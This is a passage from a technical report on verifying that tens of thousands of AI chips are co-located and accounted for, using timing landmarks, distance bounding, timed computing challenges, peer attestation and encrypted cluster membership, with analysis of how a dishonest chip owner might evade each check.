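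Comparing replies from many chips may reveal more than each reply does alone. Chips in one building share most of their route to the outside world, so their delays should be similar and should rise and fall together. IAPS suggests recording a chip's normal delay and investigating if it changes, since the chip may have moved. Nobody appears to have applied this to whole clusters, but it would be straightforward to do so. If the delay changes for all 10,000 chips at once, the network route has probably changed. If it changes for only 500 of them, the verifier should investigate where those 500 are.

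Comparing response delays would probably catch a careless owner, but a careful one could get around it. Two groups of chips can have the same delay without being in the same place, and an owner can add delay to the group that replies too quickly. Similar delays are therefore some evidence of co-location, but only when nobody is trying to fake them.

### A landmark inside the building

The obvious fix is to put a trusted landmark in the data centre. A round trip of 10 microseconds corresponds to a distance of at most 1 km through fibre, or 1.5 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Using the fibre figure, every chip that passed would be within 1 km of the landmark, and so within 2 km of every other chip. The circle would be about the size of a campus, which is good enough for most purposes.

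The landmark could also easily test all the chips at nearly the same time. If it ran the tests one after another at 10 microseconds each, 10,000 tests would take a tenth of a second. Even at a millisecond each, they would take 10 seconds, which is too short to move a server from one building to another.

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to answer, which hardly matters over 100 km but can make up almost all of the measurement over 1 km. Suppose, for illustration, that signing takes 1 millisecond. An honest chip right next to the landmark would then take 100 times longer than the 10-microsecond limit. The verifier could subtract the signing time and use *d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2, where *p* is the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign. But *p* has to be very accurate. If the verifier subtracts 1 millisecond and the owner gets the chip to sign in 0.9 milliseconds,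 the chip can be 10 km farther away through fibre and still pass. An error of only 1 per cent in the signing time changes the result by 1 km, which is the whole distance the check was supposed to measure.

In a real server, the message may also pass through a network card, an operating system and the main processor before it reaches the AI chip. Each adds a delay that varies with how busy the machine is. A check at this scale would therefore need a reply path with a short and predictable delay, ideally one built in hardware.

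The landmark also needs protection, because it sits on the premises of the party under suspicion. IAPS warns that landmarks close to an adversary can be attacked physically as well as remotely, and cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated position by about 700 km. With a single landmark in the building, the owner would need to take over only that one, and could then make it report any reply time for chips anywhere in the world.

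The owner might also move the landmark along with the chips. The check would still correctly show that they were together, but the verifier would be wrong about where they were. Landmarks outside the building could reduce this risk by timing signals to the one inside, but they could only confirm its location to within a much larger distance.

Someone the verifier trusts would have to install and seal the device, and that person could count the chips during the same visit. The landmark, however, could keep checking after the inspector left, so it would be most useful where inspectors can visit once but cannot return every month.

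### Relays and helpers

An owner could put a relay in the approved building to forward the landmark's messages to a chip somewhere else. The relay cannot sign, so each message still has to travel to the real chip and back, and each extra kilometre of fibre adds 10 microseconds to the round trip. A relay 20 km from the chip adds 200 microseconds. A strict 10-microsecond limit would catch this, but a limit that allows an extra millisecond for slow networks or slow signing would not. The formula still holds when there is a relay, so a relay helps a cheat only if the verifier allows enough spare time to cover the added delay.

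*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1993) describes a way to keep the slow signature out of the timed part. Applied to a chip, the method starts with the chip picking a string of random bits and sending the landmark a commitment, which fixes the bits without revealing them. In the timed part, the landmark sends one random bit, and the chip immediately replies with 0 if that bit matches the next one in its own string and 1 if it does not. They repeat this many times. Finally, with no time limit, the chip reveals its string and signs a record of the whole exchange.

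Comparing two bits takes a simple circuit a few billionths of a second, so the reply time is almost entirely travel time. To reply in time, a chip that is too far away has to guess each answer before the landmark's bit arrives, and it will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 30 times in a row is (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion. AI chips would need suitable hardware for the timed exchange and a direct enough connection to the landmark for the circuit's speed to be useful.

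A prover can cheat this protocol with a helper. If the distant chip gives its random bits to a device next to the landmark, that device can answer the timed questions and the chip can sign the record later. Some later protocols discourage this by ensuring that anyone who has the bits can also work out the chip's permanent key. This works well against, say, an employee with a door pass, who might let a friend in once but does not want to give the pass away for good. It is a poor deterrent for a company that owns both the chip and the helper, because the key stays within the company. For AI chips, the protection has to come from hardware that never releases the bits early, even to its owner.

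*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) covers the more general case in which several devices work together to pretend that one of them is at a certain place. It proves that, under standard assumptions, no protocol based on timing alone can prevent this, even with many landmarks.

The proof is easiest to see along a straight line, with a landmark at each end and the claimed position in the middle. The landmarks send two messages that reach the middle at the same moment, and an honest device there would combine them and reply to both ends. Now suppose the middle is empty and a helper waits on each side of it. Each helper intercepts the message from the nearer landmark and forwards a copy to the other helper. Each then has both messages in time to send the correct reply to its nearer landmark exactly when an honest reply would have passed it. Both landmarks therefore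 receive correct replies on time, even though no device is at the claimed position.

The helpers succeed because they can calculate anything that the honest device could. If the reply also needs a signature from a key that exists only inside one chip, they have to wait for that chip to sign. The result is therefore less damaging for AI chips than it first sounds, but the check depends on the key staying inside the chip. If the owner can copy keys out of the chips, adding more landmarks will not fix the check.

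Chandran, Goyal and colleagues also found a way around their own result by having the landmarks send more data than the helpers can store. This relies on the helpers having limited storage, which is a doubtful assumption to make about the owner of a data centre.

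## Timed computing challenges

In a timed challenge, the verifier tests the chips as a group by setting a computation that the stated number of chips can finish together within a fixed time. The prover passes by returning the right answer before the deadline. Reuel and colleagues suggest one such challenge, proof of work. Ordinary proof of work would not show co-location, but a different kind of task might.

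### What a proof of work shows

*Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols* (Jakobsson and Juels, 1999) defines a proof of work as a protocol in which a prover shows a verifier that she has done a certain amount of computation in a specified time interval. A proof of work is (*w*, *p*)-hard if a prover who performs at most *w* steps in that interval convinces the verifier with a probability of at most about *p*. The verifier should also be able to check the answer with much less computation than the prover needed to find it.

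Their example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse except by trial and error. The verifier picks a random string of bits, applies the function, and gives the prover the output along with all but *k* of the bits. The prover tries the 2ᵏ possible values of the missing bits until one produces the right output. The verifier can check the answer by computing the function once.

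Suppose each of the firm's 10,000 chips can try a billion values a second. If the verifier hides 49 bits, there are about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ possible values, and the chips can try them all in 56 seconds. With only 9,000 chips, the full search would take almost 63 seconds. A 60-second limit would still rarely reveal that 1,000 chips were missing, because the search usually ends before the last value, and 9,000 chips would find the answer within the limit about 96 per cent of the time.

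The verifier can reduce the role of luck by setting many small puzzles. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) gives the statistics for similar puzzles. The time to solve one puzzle follows an exponential distribution, so the total time for *n* puzzles has a relative spread of 1/√*n*. On that basis, the verifier would need about 1,000 puzzles to tell 9,000 chips from 10,000 with a 5 per cent chance of each kind of error.

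Even a perfect measurement of this sort would not show where the chips are, because each chip can search its own share of the values without hearing from the others. Chips only need to receive the puzzle at the start and send back the answer at the end. A chip on the far side of the world is about 20,000 km away, so its messages take 0.1 seconds each way through fibre. Scattering the chips over the globe therefore adds about 0.2 seconds to a 60-second task, which the firm could make up for with 34 extra chips. A pass shows that the firm could use the computing capacity of roughly 10,000 chips, wherever they were.

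Proof of work is known to be easy to divide among separate machines. Jakobsson and Juels assume for simplicity that messages take no time, and they note that most constructions let the prover work in parallel. They propose using this to share the work of minting electronic coins among a large group of untrusted devices. Daian, Eyal and colleagues, in *PieceWork*, call proof of work "naturally outsourceable" and blame this for the large pools that dominate cryptocurrency mining. Proof of work is more useful where location does not matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using it to confirm that chips declared to be mining cryptocurrency are doing so.

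A purely sequential task fails because it cannot be divided among chips. Jakobsson and Juels describe time-lock puzzles, in which each step needs the result of the one before. One fast chip would finish such a puzzle as quickly as 10,000, so the verifier would learn only how fast that chip is.

Jakobsson and Juels also identify two problems that any timed challenge has to avoid, the first of which is precomputation. In an early scheme against junk email, the sender had to solve a puzzle based on the addresses and the time. A spammer could know all of these in advance and start on the puzzle early. A verifier of chips should therefore start each challenge with a new random number.

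The second problem is that a prover may be able to solve two puzzles together with less work than separately. This matters if a firm has two sites and the verifier wants to measure both. The verifier should challenge both sites at the same time, so that the same chips cannot answer both challenges, and should choose puzzles for which solving them together saves no work.

### Rounds that wait for every chip

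No published protocol or prototype appears to use a timed challenge to test whether a large set of AI chips is in one place. The closest work is in data storage, where *How to Tell if Your Cloud Files Are Vulnerable to Drive Crashes* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to check whether a storage company has really spread a customer's file over several hard drives. The paper compares this to checking whether a pizza shop has two ovens by timing an order of two dozen pizzas, which would take an hour with two ovens and two hours with one.

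In the protocol by Bowers and colleagues, the customer and the company first agree which blocks of the file go on which drive. The customer then asks for one random block from each drive. An honest company can read them all at once, but a company with too few drives has to read two blocks from the same drive, which takes longer. The contents of the blocks determine which blocks the company must read next, so it cannot start a step before finishing the previous one. They call this a lock-step challenge. On their own equipment, the protocol could distinguish three drives from two for files of at least 100 megabytes. They also tried it on Mozy, a commercial backup service.

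The same idea can be adapted to chips. The design below and its figures are illustrative arithmetic and have not been tested.

1. The verifier sends a new random number, from which every chip derives its first task.
2. Each chip completes its task and sends a short digest of the result to all the others.
3. Each chip combines the 10,000 digests into one number and derives its next task from that number.
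4. After thousands of rounds, the prover returns the final number and the verifier stops the clock.

No chip can begin a round until it has received the signal from the farthest chip, so distance adds a delay to every round, not just once. Suppose a challenge has 60,000 rounds that each take 1 millisecond in one building, for a total of 60 seconds. If the firm splits the chips between two sites 100 km apart, signal travel adds at least half a millisecond to each round, and the challenge takes at least 90 seconds.

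The smallest separation the verifier can detect depends on how long a round takes. If a round takes time *t* in one building and signals travel at speed *v*, a separation *d* adds at least *d*/*v* to the round. If the verifier tolerates a timing error of up to a fraction *e* of *t*, it can detect the separation only if *d* > *e* × *t* × *v*. The table sets *v* to the speed of light in fibre, 200 km per millisecond.

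| Time per round | Smallest separation that shows, with a 10% tolerance | With a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 100 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 200 km |
| 1 millisecond | 20 km | 2 km |
| 50 microseconds | 1 km | 100 m |

Very short rounds are difficult even for an honest firm. In a 50-microsecond round, the chips have to do some work and then exchange digests through several layers of network switches. With a 10 per cent tolerance, the verifier would have to know the length of the round to within 5 microseconds, and congestion at one switch could cause a delay that long.

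Random variation averages out over thousands of rounds, so most of the error comes from not knowing how fast an honest cluster should be. The verifier has to measure a baseline, and the firm has a motive to run slowly during that measurement because a slow baseline makes later challenges easier to pass. The verifier can reduce this risk by measuring the baseline while an inspector who has just counted the chips is still on site, and by comparing it with results from similar clusters elsewhere.

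A verifier who controls the building's connection to the outside world would not need short rounds. The verifier could cut the connection for a minute while the chips work, instead of recording its traffic as Cankaya and colleagues propose. Distant chips could not contribute during that minute, so an ordinary proof of work would be enough to show capacity inside the building. Limiting the traffic would not be enough, because a distant chip needs only a few bytes to receive a puzzle and return the answer. The verifier would also have to be sure that there was no second cable or radio link.

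### Missing chips and repeated work

A challenge should also reveal missing chips. If a share *f* of the chips is absent and the rest take over their work, the computing time is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*). With 10 per cent missing, it grows by 11 per cent, just enough to exceed a 10 per cent tolerance. Removing 750 chips, about the number that matters under the November export rule, adds only 8.1 per cent, so the verifier would need a tighter tolerance to detect it.

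That calculation assumes that the chips spend the whole round computing. If they compute for half of each round and wait for messages during the other half, removing 10 per cent of them lengthens the round by only 5.6 per cent. Short rounds make distance easier to detect, but the chips spend most of a short round waiting, which makes missing chips harder to detect. If computing takes up only a tenth of each round, a firm with 5,000 of its 10,000 chips in another city could leave those 5,000 out of the challenge and take just 10 per cent longer.

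Using a long challenge to measure the number of chips and a short one to test distance would not solve this. The distant half could take part in the long challenge, where the delay hardly matters, and sit out the short one. The check would work only if something prevented the nearby chips from doing the distant chips' share of the short challenge.

Making the chips exchange large amounts of data may help, because the link between two sites may have little bandwidth, but only if the receiving chip cannot recompute the data instead. Suppose that in one round a chip must multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices and send the product to another chip. In 16-bit numbers, the product is 134 megabytes, which takes 2.7 milliseconds to send over a 400 Gbit/s link. If the task generates both matrices from a short random seed, the receiving chip can generate them too. An H100 at its rated speed can then do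 the multiplication in 1.1 milliseconds, which is faster than waiting for the result.

Repeating work still takes computing time, and the verifier can increase that time by making each result depend on a long history of earlier results. Alternatively, each chip could hold data that no other chip can reproduce.

### Lessons from supercomputing

Supercomputer operators already measure their machines with a large joint computation, the LINPACK benchmark, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers. It solves *N* equations in *N* unknowns. The main step is LU factorisation, which rewrites the *N* × *N* matrix of coefficients as the product of a lower and an upper triangular matrix and takes about (2/3)*N*³ operations. The machine does this in dependent rounds, working through the matrix one block of columns at a time, because the other processors need the result from each block before they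 can finish updating their own parts.

LU factorisation also requires a minimum amount of communication, however it is programmed. Hong and Kung proved the first such result in 1981, for moving data between the fast and slow memory of one machine during ordinary matrix multiplication. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin later extended it to parallel machines. *Communication-optimal parallel and sequential QR and LU factorizations* (2008) explains that the result carries over to LU factorisation because two matrices can be multiplied by factorising a suitably arranged larger one, so factorising cannot need much less communication than multiplying. *Minimizing Communication in Linear Algebra* (2009) covers almost all standard direct methods and adds a minimum for the number of separate messages, which matters here because each message incurs a delay that increases with distance.

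*On the Parallel I/O Optimality of Linear Algebra Kernels* (2020) gives an exact figure for LU factorisation. With *P* processors that can each store *M* numbers, each processor has to exchange at least

(2/3)*N*³ / (*P*√*M*)

numbers. If the matrix just fills the combined memory, *M* equals *N*²/*P* and the minimum becomes (2/3)*N*²/√*P*. Doubling *N* then multiplies the computing by eight but the exchange only by four. The verifier can therefore set the balance between the two by choosing the size of the matrix.

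Suppose each of the 10,000 chips performs 50 trillion operations a second and holds 10 billion numbers of 8 bytes each. A matrix with 10 million rows fills their memory, and factorising it takes at least 22 minutes. Each chip has to exchange at least 5.3 terabytes, which takes 107 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second.

If the chips were instead split evenly between two buildings joined by a single 400 Gbit/s fibre, a simple division of the work would require each building to receive a quarter of the matrix, or 200 terabytes, from the other. The transfer would take 67 minutes, three times as long as the whole computation should take, so the verifier would notice. With a hundred fibres, it would take only 40 seconds, and the verifier could easily miss the split.

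Distance has even less effect at this size. If the chips process 1,000 columns at a time, the factorisation has 10,000 steps averaging about 133 milliseconds each. Under the earlier formula, a 10 per cent tolerance would hide any separation of less than about 2,700 km. A matrix with 1 million rows shortens the average step to 1.3 milliseconds and reduces the separation that could be hidden to 27 km, but the whole computation then takes only slightly more than a second. The verifier could repeat it many times, with each answer determining the next matrix.

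The minimum communication is a poor guide to what an honest firm will achieve. *On the Parallel I/O Optimality of Linear Algebra Kernels* (2021) reports that earlier methods could need up to seven times the minimum for LU factorisation. A firm with ordinary software may therefore fail if the verifier bases the deadline on the minimum, but a deadline based on ordinary software gives a firm with better software extra time, which it could use to hide a slow link.

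The standard results also don't cover methods of multiplying matrices that need fewer operations, such as Strassen's. *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2011) gives separate minimums for the communication those methods require. A verifier would have to either allow for them or forbid them, and a ban is hard to enforce when the verifier receives only the answer.

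The verifier checks a solution to the equations by multiplying the matrix by the solution and comparing the result with the right-hand side. This takes about 2*N*² operations, which for 10 million equations is less than a three-millionth of the work of finding the solution. One chip could do the arithmetic in about 4 seconds, generating the matrix from its seed a piece at a time.

To check a matrix product *C* = *AB*, Monfared and colleagues use a method by Freivalds. The verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. A wrong product passes each check with probability at most one half, so it passes five with probability at most 1 in 32. For matrices with 32,768 rows, five checks take about 2,000 times less work than the multiplication.

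In a chain of rounds, the verifier also has to check that the intermediate results are genuine, since a firm could invent some of them to avoid waiting for distant chips. The firm could send a digest that commits it to all its intermediate results, and the verifier could then check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the rounds were false, checking 300 of them would reveal this about 95 per cent of the time. Faking so few rounds would hide only 1 per cent of the delay, and faking enough to hide much more would be much easier to detect. The arithmetic has to be exact, because chips round decimals slightly differently and a tiny difference would change every later task. Monfared and colleagues suggest using whole-number arithmetic.

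### Tests on single chips

Monfared and colleagues have come closest to trying timed challenges on AI chips, though they test one chip at a time. They wanted to know whether an outsider could tell how heavily a chip was being used without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. They ran four kinds of test on two Nvidia chips, the older and smaller T4 and the H100:

- A proof of work based on a function that needs a lot of memory, which makes it harder to hand over to other kinds of hardware.
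- A sequential puzzle that requires a long series of squarings. They ran hundreds of copies at once to occupy more of the chip.
- A proof of work based on multiplying matrices, which uses the same circuits as training.
- A memory test, in which the chip stores a large block of random data and has to compute an answer from it when a challenge arrives at a random moment.

The first three tests slowed down when the chip was also running a language model. On the T4, the first proof of work slowed down more with a model that used about 9 gigabytes of memory than with one that used 2 gigabytes. The times for the sequential puzzle varied much less than those for proof of work, so a verifier would need fewer repetitions.

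In the memory test, data filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the chip's own, and the two sets of timings were easy to tell apart. A language model with 72 billion parameters did not fit alongside the data, so some of the data spilled into the slower host memory, which caused a detectable delay.

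The memory test also interfered least with normal work. It hardly affected power use or the language model's speed, whereas the other three tests ran continuously, used noticeably more power and slowed the model. However, the 60 gigabytes it occupies remain unavailable for anything else.

These results are promising, but a regulator could not act on them yet. Monfared and colleagues do not set pass marks or measure rates of false passes and false alarms, and they say the tests are not cryptographic proof. They use the term "co-location detection", but they seem to mean detecting two jobs on one chip, not many chips in one building.

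Still, the memory test might address the problem of nearby chips standing in for distant ones. If each of the 10,000 chips had to hold its own 60 gigabytes of random data, the total would be 600 terabytes. Five thousand H100s have only 400 terabytes of their own memory, so the other 200 terabytes would have to go into slower memory. A challenge could then make every round depend on pieces chosen at random from all 600 terabytes. It is unknown whether the extra delay from the slower memory would be detectable in rounds of 50 microseconds, because each chip could read only a small part of its data in that time.

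The data would also have to be hard to recreate. Truly random data meets this condition, but sending 600 terabytes of it over a 400 Gbit/s line takes more than three hours. *Pebbling and Proofs of Work* (Dwork, Naor and Wee, 2005) addresses a similar problem for puzzles that rely on a large random table, and presents a compact representation of the table. A compact representation is quick to send, but a chip could also use it to rebuild data that it was supposed to be storing. For a co-location challenge, rebuilding would therefore have to take much longer than a round.

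### Substitutes, faults and lost working time

The firm could pass a challenge with different chips from the ones it bought. If a newer model is 2.5 times as fast, 4,000 of them can do the work of 10,000 old ones. Bowers and colleagues faced the same objection about faster drives and answered that a company trying to save money would not buy expensive hardware just to cheat. They consider protection against a truly malicious company technically infeasible. Their answer works fairly well for smuggling, since a reseller would gain little by replacing old chips with newer, more valuable ones, but it works badly for a state willing to pay to hide chips from a treaty partner.

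Timing can help identify a chip's model. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* measured how long each part of a chip takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern showed no division in a V100 from 2017, two equal halves in an H200, and two joined pieces of silicon in a B200. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences for the same purpose, but these reveal only the model, not the individual chip.

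The memory pattern might also identify individual chips. It stayed almost constant on one chip during six hours at full load, and the method correctly distinguished that chip from another. But the two chips were different products, so this does not prove that the method could distinguish one H100 from another, and the paper relies on earlier research for that claim. Whether the verifier uses this pattern or the secret key inside each chip, the identity test has to be part of the challenge. Otherwise the firm could use one set of chips for the identity test and another for the computation.

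Faults cause false alarms, because a challenge that waits for every chip stops if one fails. The firm should therefore be able to list its broken chips beforehand and leave them out. If 50 of the 10,000 are broken, the others need only 0.5 per cent more time. A slow chip causes more delay than a dead one that has been left out. If a single chip overheats and runs 10 per cent slower, every round that consists mainly of computing takes almost 10 per cent longer, about as much as if 900 chips were missing. The verifier could let the firm remove slow chips and try again, provided the firm names them and an inspector can look at them later.

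The challenge also takes the chips away from paid work. Sixty seconds on 10,000 chips uses 167 chip-hours, which would cost about $330 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Interrupting a training run probably costs more, because the firm has to save the run's state and restart it. If that takes ten minutes, a weekly challenge uses about 0.1 per cent of the cluster's time. A cloud company would also have to interrupt its customers, and may ask for notice. A few minutes' notice would be enough to save the work in progress, but several days' notice would give the firm time to bring in borrowed chips.

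## Chips that identify each other

A timed challenge measures what a group of chips can compute, so the verifier needs another way to identify the chips that took part. In mutual attestation, the other method that Reuel and colleagues suggest, the chips check one another's identities and send signed reports to the verifier, who combines them into a map of the cluster. Nobody appears to have published a protocol for doing this with AI chips, but existing products and proposals include several of the parts.

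### Who vouches for what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has an architecture for remote attestation that names several separate roles. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, from NVIDIA, uses the same terms for NVIDIA's switches and network cards. The table applies them to the firm's 10,000 chips.

| Role | Task | In the example |
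|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence of its identity and state | Each AI chip |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's key | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements that approved firmware should give | The manufacturer |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the endorsements and reference values | A regulator, or a service it trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The official who licenses the firm's next order |

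A regulator can rely on Nvidia's own checking service, or it could download the reference values for AI chips, network cards and switches and make the comparison itself. The IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* explains how to download these values.

The manufacturer is harder to replace as endorser, because it put the keys in the chips. Some states that sign a treaty may not trust an American company in that role. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests, for a related design, that every party monitoring production publish its own list of the devices' public keys. Outsiders could then check that the lists agree.

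In mutual attestation, a chip keeps its ordinary role as an attester but also does part of the verifier's work, by checking its peers' signatures before it reports.

### From challenges to a map

The following protocol is an illustration, not a published design.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. The verifier holds a list of the 10,000 certificates.
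2. At an unannounced moment, the verifier sends every chip a new random number, which determines the peers that each chip has to contact.
3. Each chip sends a fresh challenge to a peer through a particular network port and starts a clock.
4. The peer replies and the chip stops the clock. The peer then signs a record of the exchange, as in distance bounding.
5. The chip checks the signature against the peer's certificate. It signs a report that gives the peer's identity, the port, the round-trip time and the verifier's random number.
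6. The verifier checks the reports and draws a map with a dot for each chip and a line between any two chips whose exchange was fast enough.

The verifier has to choose the pairs. If the firm chose them, it could split its chips between two cities and still keep every exchange within one building.

The verifier also has to assemble the map from many devices, because each network card or switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out. Operators have management software that shows the whole cluster, but according to the paper a regulator probably could not rely on it, since the owner might tamper with it cheaply and data centres mix equipment from different suppliers.

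### How many pairs to measure

Ten thousand chips form about 50 million pairs, so measuring every pair would be slow. If each chip contacts ten random peers instead, the total is at most 100,000 measurements.

If a share *f* of the chips is at a second site, a random pair has one chip at each site with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). If 10 per cent of the chips are there, this probability is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, so about 18,000 of the 100,000 measurements would run between the two sites. The verifier could detect a split this large with far fewer measurements, as the next table shows.

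| Chips at the second site | Chance that a random pair straddles the sites | Random pairs needed for a 99% chance of including one that does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 24 |
| 750 | 14% | 31 |
| 50 | 1% | About 460 |
| 1 | 0.02% | About 23,000 |

Ten peers per chip is still a sensible number because it tests every chip. A single chip in another city would be slow in all ten exchanges it started, so the verifier would know which chip it was.

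Measuring random pairs also limits how far apart the chips in the whole group can be. With ten random peers each, any two of the 10,000 chips are almost certainly connected by a chain of five or fewer measurements. If passing each measurement means two chips are within 1 km of each other, no two chips in the group can be more than 5 km apart. Measuring only neighbours would give no useful limit, because a long chain of chips could stretch across a country with every link under 1 km.

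Each chip would start ten exchanges and answer about ten more. If each exchange took half a second, including the signature, the chip would finish in about 10 seconds, too little time for anyone to move anything. Measuring every pair at that rate would take each chip about 83 minutes.

A map also tolerates faults better than a computation that has to wait for every chip. A broken chip appears as a dot with no lines, and a congested switch slows the exchanges of the chips behind it. Chips split between two sites appear as two groups of dots, with many lines inside each group and none between them. The verifier can therefore often tell a fault from a split, although chips behind a badly congested switch could look like a small second site until the verifier repeated the test.

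### Why a signature does not show nearness

Signed messages between chips are no better evidence that the chips are close together than signed replies to a verifier, because a signature is valid at any distance. The exchange therefore has to be timed or tied to a physical link.

When chips time their exchanges with each other, each chip acts as a landmark for the others. A distance of 5 km between two halls would add about 50 microseconds to every exchange between them, and a relay would only increase the delay. The verifier does not need to install a landmark in the building, but it must trust the clocks and firmware of chips that the prover holds. It also needs a baseline for the normal delay from the hall's switches, as it would for a timed challenge.

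Some physical links can help show that chips are close together. The copper cables that join chips within a rack, for example, carry data at such high rates that they work over only a few metres. If a chip could sign a statement identifying the chip that responded over such a cable, the verifier would have good evidence that the two were in the same rack or adjacent ones. Extra equipment might extend the link, so the verifier should also measure how long signals take to cross it.

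If each rack of 72 chips could prove that it was complete, the verifier could treat the rack as one unit. The firm's 139 racks form only 9,591 pairs, few enough for the verifier to measure every one.

Even a perfect map would not show which country the chips are in. But once the verifier knows they are all within 5 km of one another, it needs to locate only one of them. If that chip is within 100 km of an outside landmark, the rest are within 105 km.

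### What Nvidia's hardware can attest

Nvidia built attestation into its chips and switches for confidential computing, which prevents a machine's owner from reading the data that a customer processes on it. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how a chip, when it starts, derives a key pair for attestation from a secret built into its circuits and measurements of its firmware. A separate device identity key signs the certificate for the new public key. Before asking for the chip's report, the verifier checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain.

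H100s can do this too, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software cannot confirm their identities by attestation. According to Nvidia's *Attestation*, the chip must be attached to a confidential virtual machine, so a firm that runs its H100s in the ordinary way would have to change its set-up.

For servers with eight H100 or H200 chips, Nvidia offers a mode that covers all eight chips and the four switches between them. Attestation in this mode measures the configuration of the chips and switches, but Nvidia left NVLink, its fast connection between chips, unencrypted to improve performance. The newer HGX B200 and B300 servers encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight chips, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. In Nvidia's own tests on a B300 server, confidential computing reduced a language model's output by 1 to 7.5 per cent when it was answering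 queries. The tests did not cover training.

At the scale of a rack, NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, updated in March 2026, lists everything that a switch tray in a GB200 system can attest:

- the firmware of its switch chips
- the software of its management controller
- the start-up code and settings of its processor
- the configuration of a programmable chip on the board
- the program that loads its operating system.

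The list omits which AI chips are connected to the switches and how long messages between them take. Two switch trays could therefore give equally good replies even if they were in different countries. The components also only answer requests. The management controller collects their signed measurements and passes them to the outside verifier, but no AI chip challenges another.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack connects 72 chips so that each can reach any other through a single switch. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that confidential computing now covers the whole rack. NVIDIA also says that the switch trays give operators detailed measurements of each link. If the trays signed these measurements with their attested keys, a verifier would have much of the information needed to map a rack.

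Proving that the components belong together remains difficult. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk at a confidential computing conference, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) list this among the challenges their team has encountered. They want to bind separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can substitute a part or relay its replies from elsewhere. This is the co-location problem at the scale of a single rack, and the firm in the example has 139 racks.

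### Encrypted links as a membership list

Encryption offers another way to find out which chips form a cluster. If chips encrypt everything they send to one another, only chips with the right keys can join the work. Whoever hands out the keys then has a list of the members and can limit how many there are.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two ways to set such a limit. With a fixed set, the manufacturer or another trusted party authorises each chip to connect only to the others in its group. With an adjustable cap, each chip can authenticate its peers and connect to a limited number of them, and only a regulator or similar body can change that number.

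A fixed set of chips is awkward to maintain because chips fail. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Any membership list for a cluster of this size therefore needs a secure way to admit replacements.

Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol for forming an encrypted cluster. The operator first lists which other devices each device will need to communicate with. A trusted processor at each device requests permission from an outside authority to send data to the devices on its list, and receives their public keys. It then creates a temporary key for its own traffic and sends each approved recipient a copy encrypted with that recipient's public key, so that the recipient can decrypt the data. The authority therefore has a record of the cluster before any work begins.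 In a variant, the processors look up the public keys in a local table, so no outside authority is needed, but none has a record of the cluster.

By one estimate, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power if the chip had no special circuits for encryption. Authenticating only a random sample of the traffic would take less computing power, but it would leave the data readable and let some altered messages through.

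Much of the necessary hardware now exists. Nvidia encrypts the links inside some servers, and its newest network cards can encrypt traffic between chips in different racks. But confidential computing gives the encryption keys to the customer, and a regulator would need to issue those keys or at least see a reliable record of who has them.

A membership list is evidence that chips are connected, but it doesn't show that they are co-located, because encrypted data can travel any distance. To show co-location, the devices would also have to time each other's responses when they exchange keys. The list may also be incomplete. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge between supposedly separate clusters and pass along the averaged corrections from training. Such a bridge could be used to evade a limit on the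 size of training runs, though it would matter little to a seller looking for missing chips.

### A trusted processor beside each chip

The trusted processors in Petrie and Aarne's protocol are part of a larger proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Its two main components are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor, whose design outsiders can audit, monitors the AI chip to check that its use follows agreed rules. The enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip and makes them hard to tamper with.

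In the version they consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the verifier does not have to trust the chip's inner workings. This design would suit a co-location check, although they do not propose one, because the processor would have its own key and an accurate clock, and could answer a timed challenge without the unpredictable delays of the server's operating system.

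The drawback is how long it would take to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the processor into new AI chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace older ones in leading AI development. Replacing the network card with a modified one would be quicker and could work with chips already in use. A firmware update would be quicker still, but its security would depend on the chip's existing protection. For the firm's existing chips, the only practical option in the near term is probably an update from Nvidia that adds peer challenges.

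### Proof of Cloud

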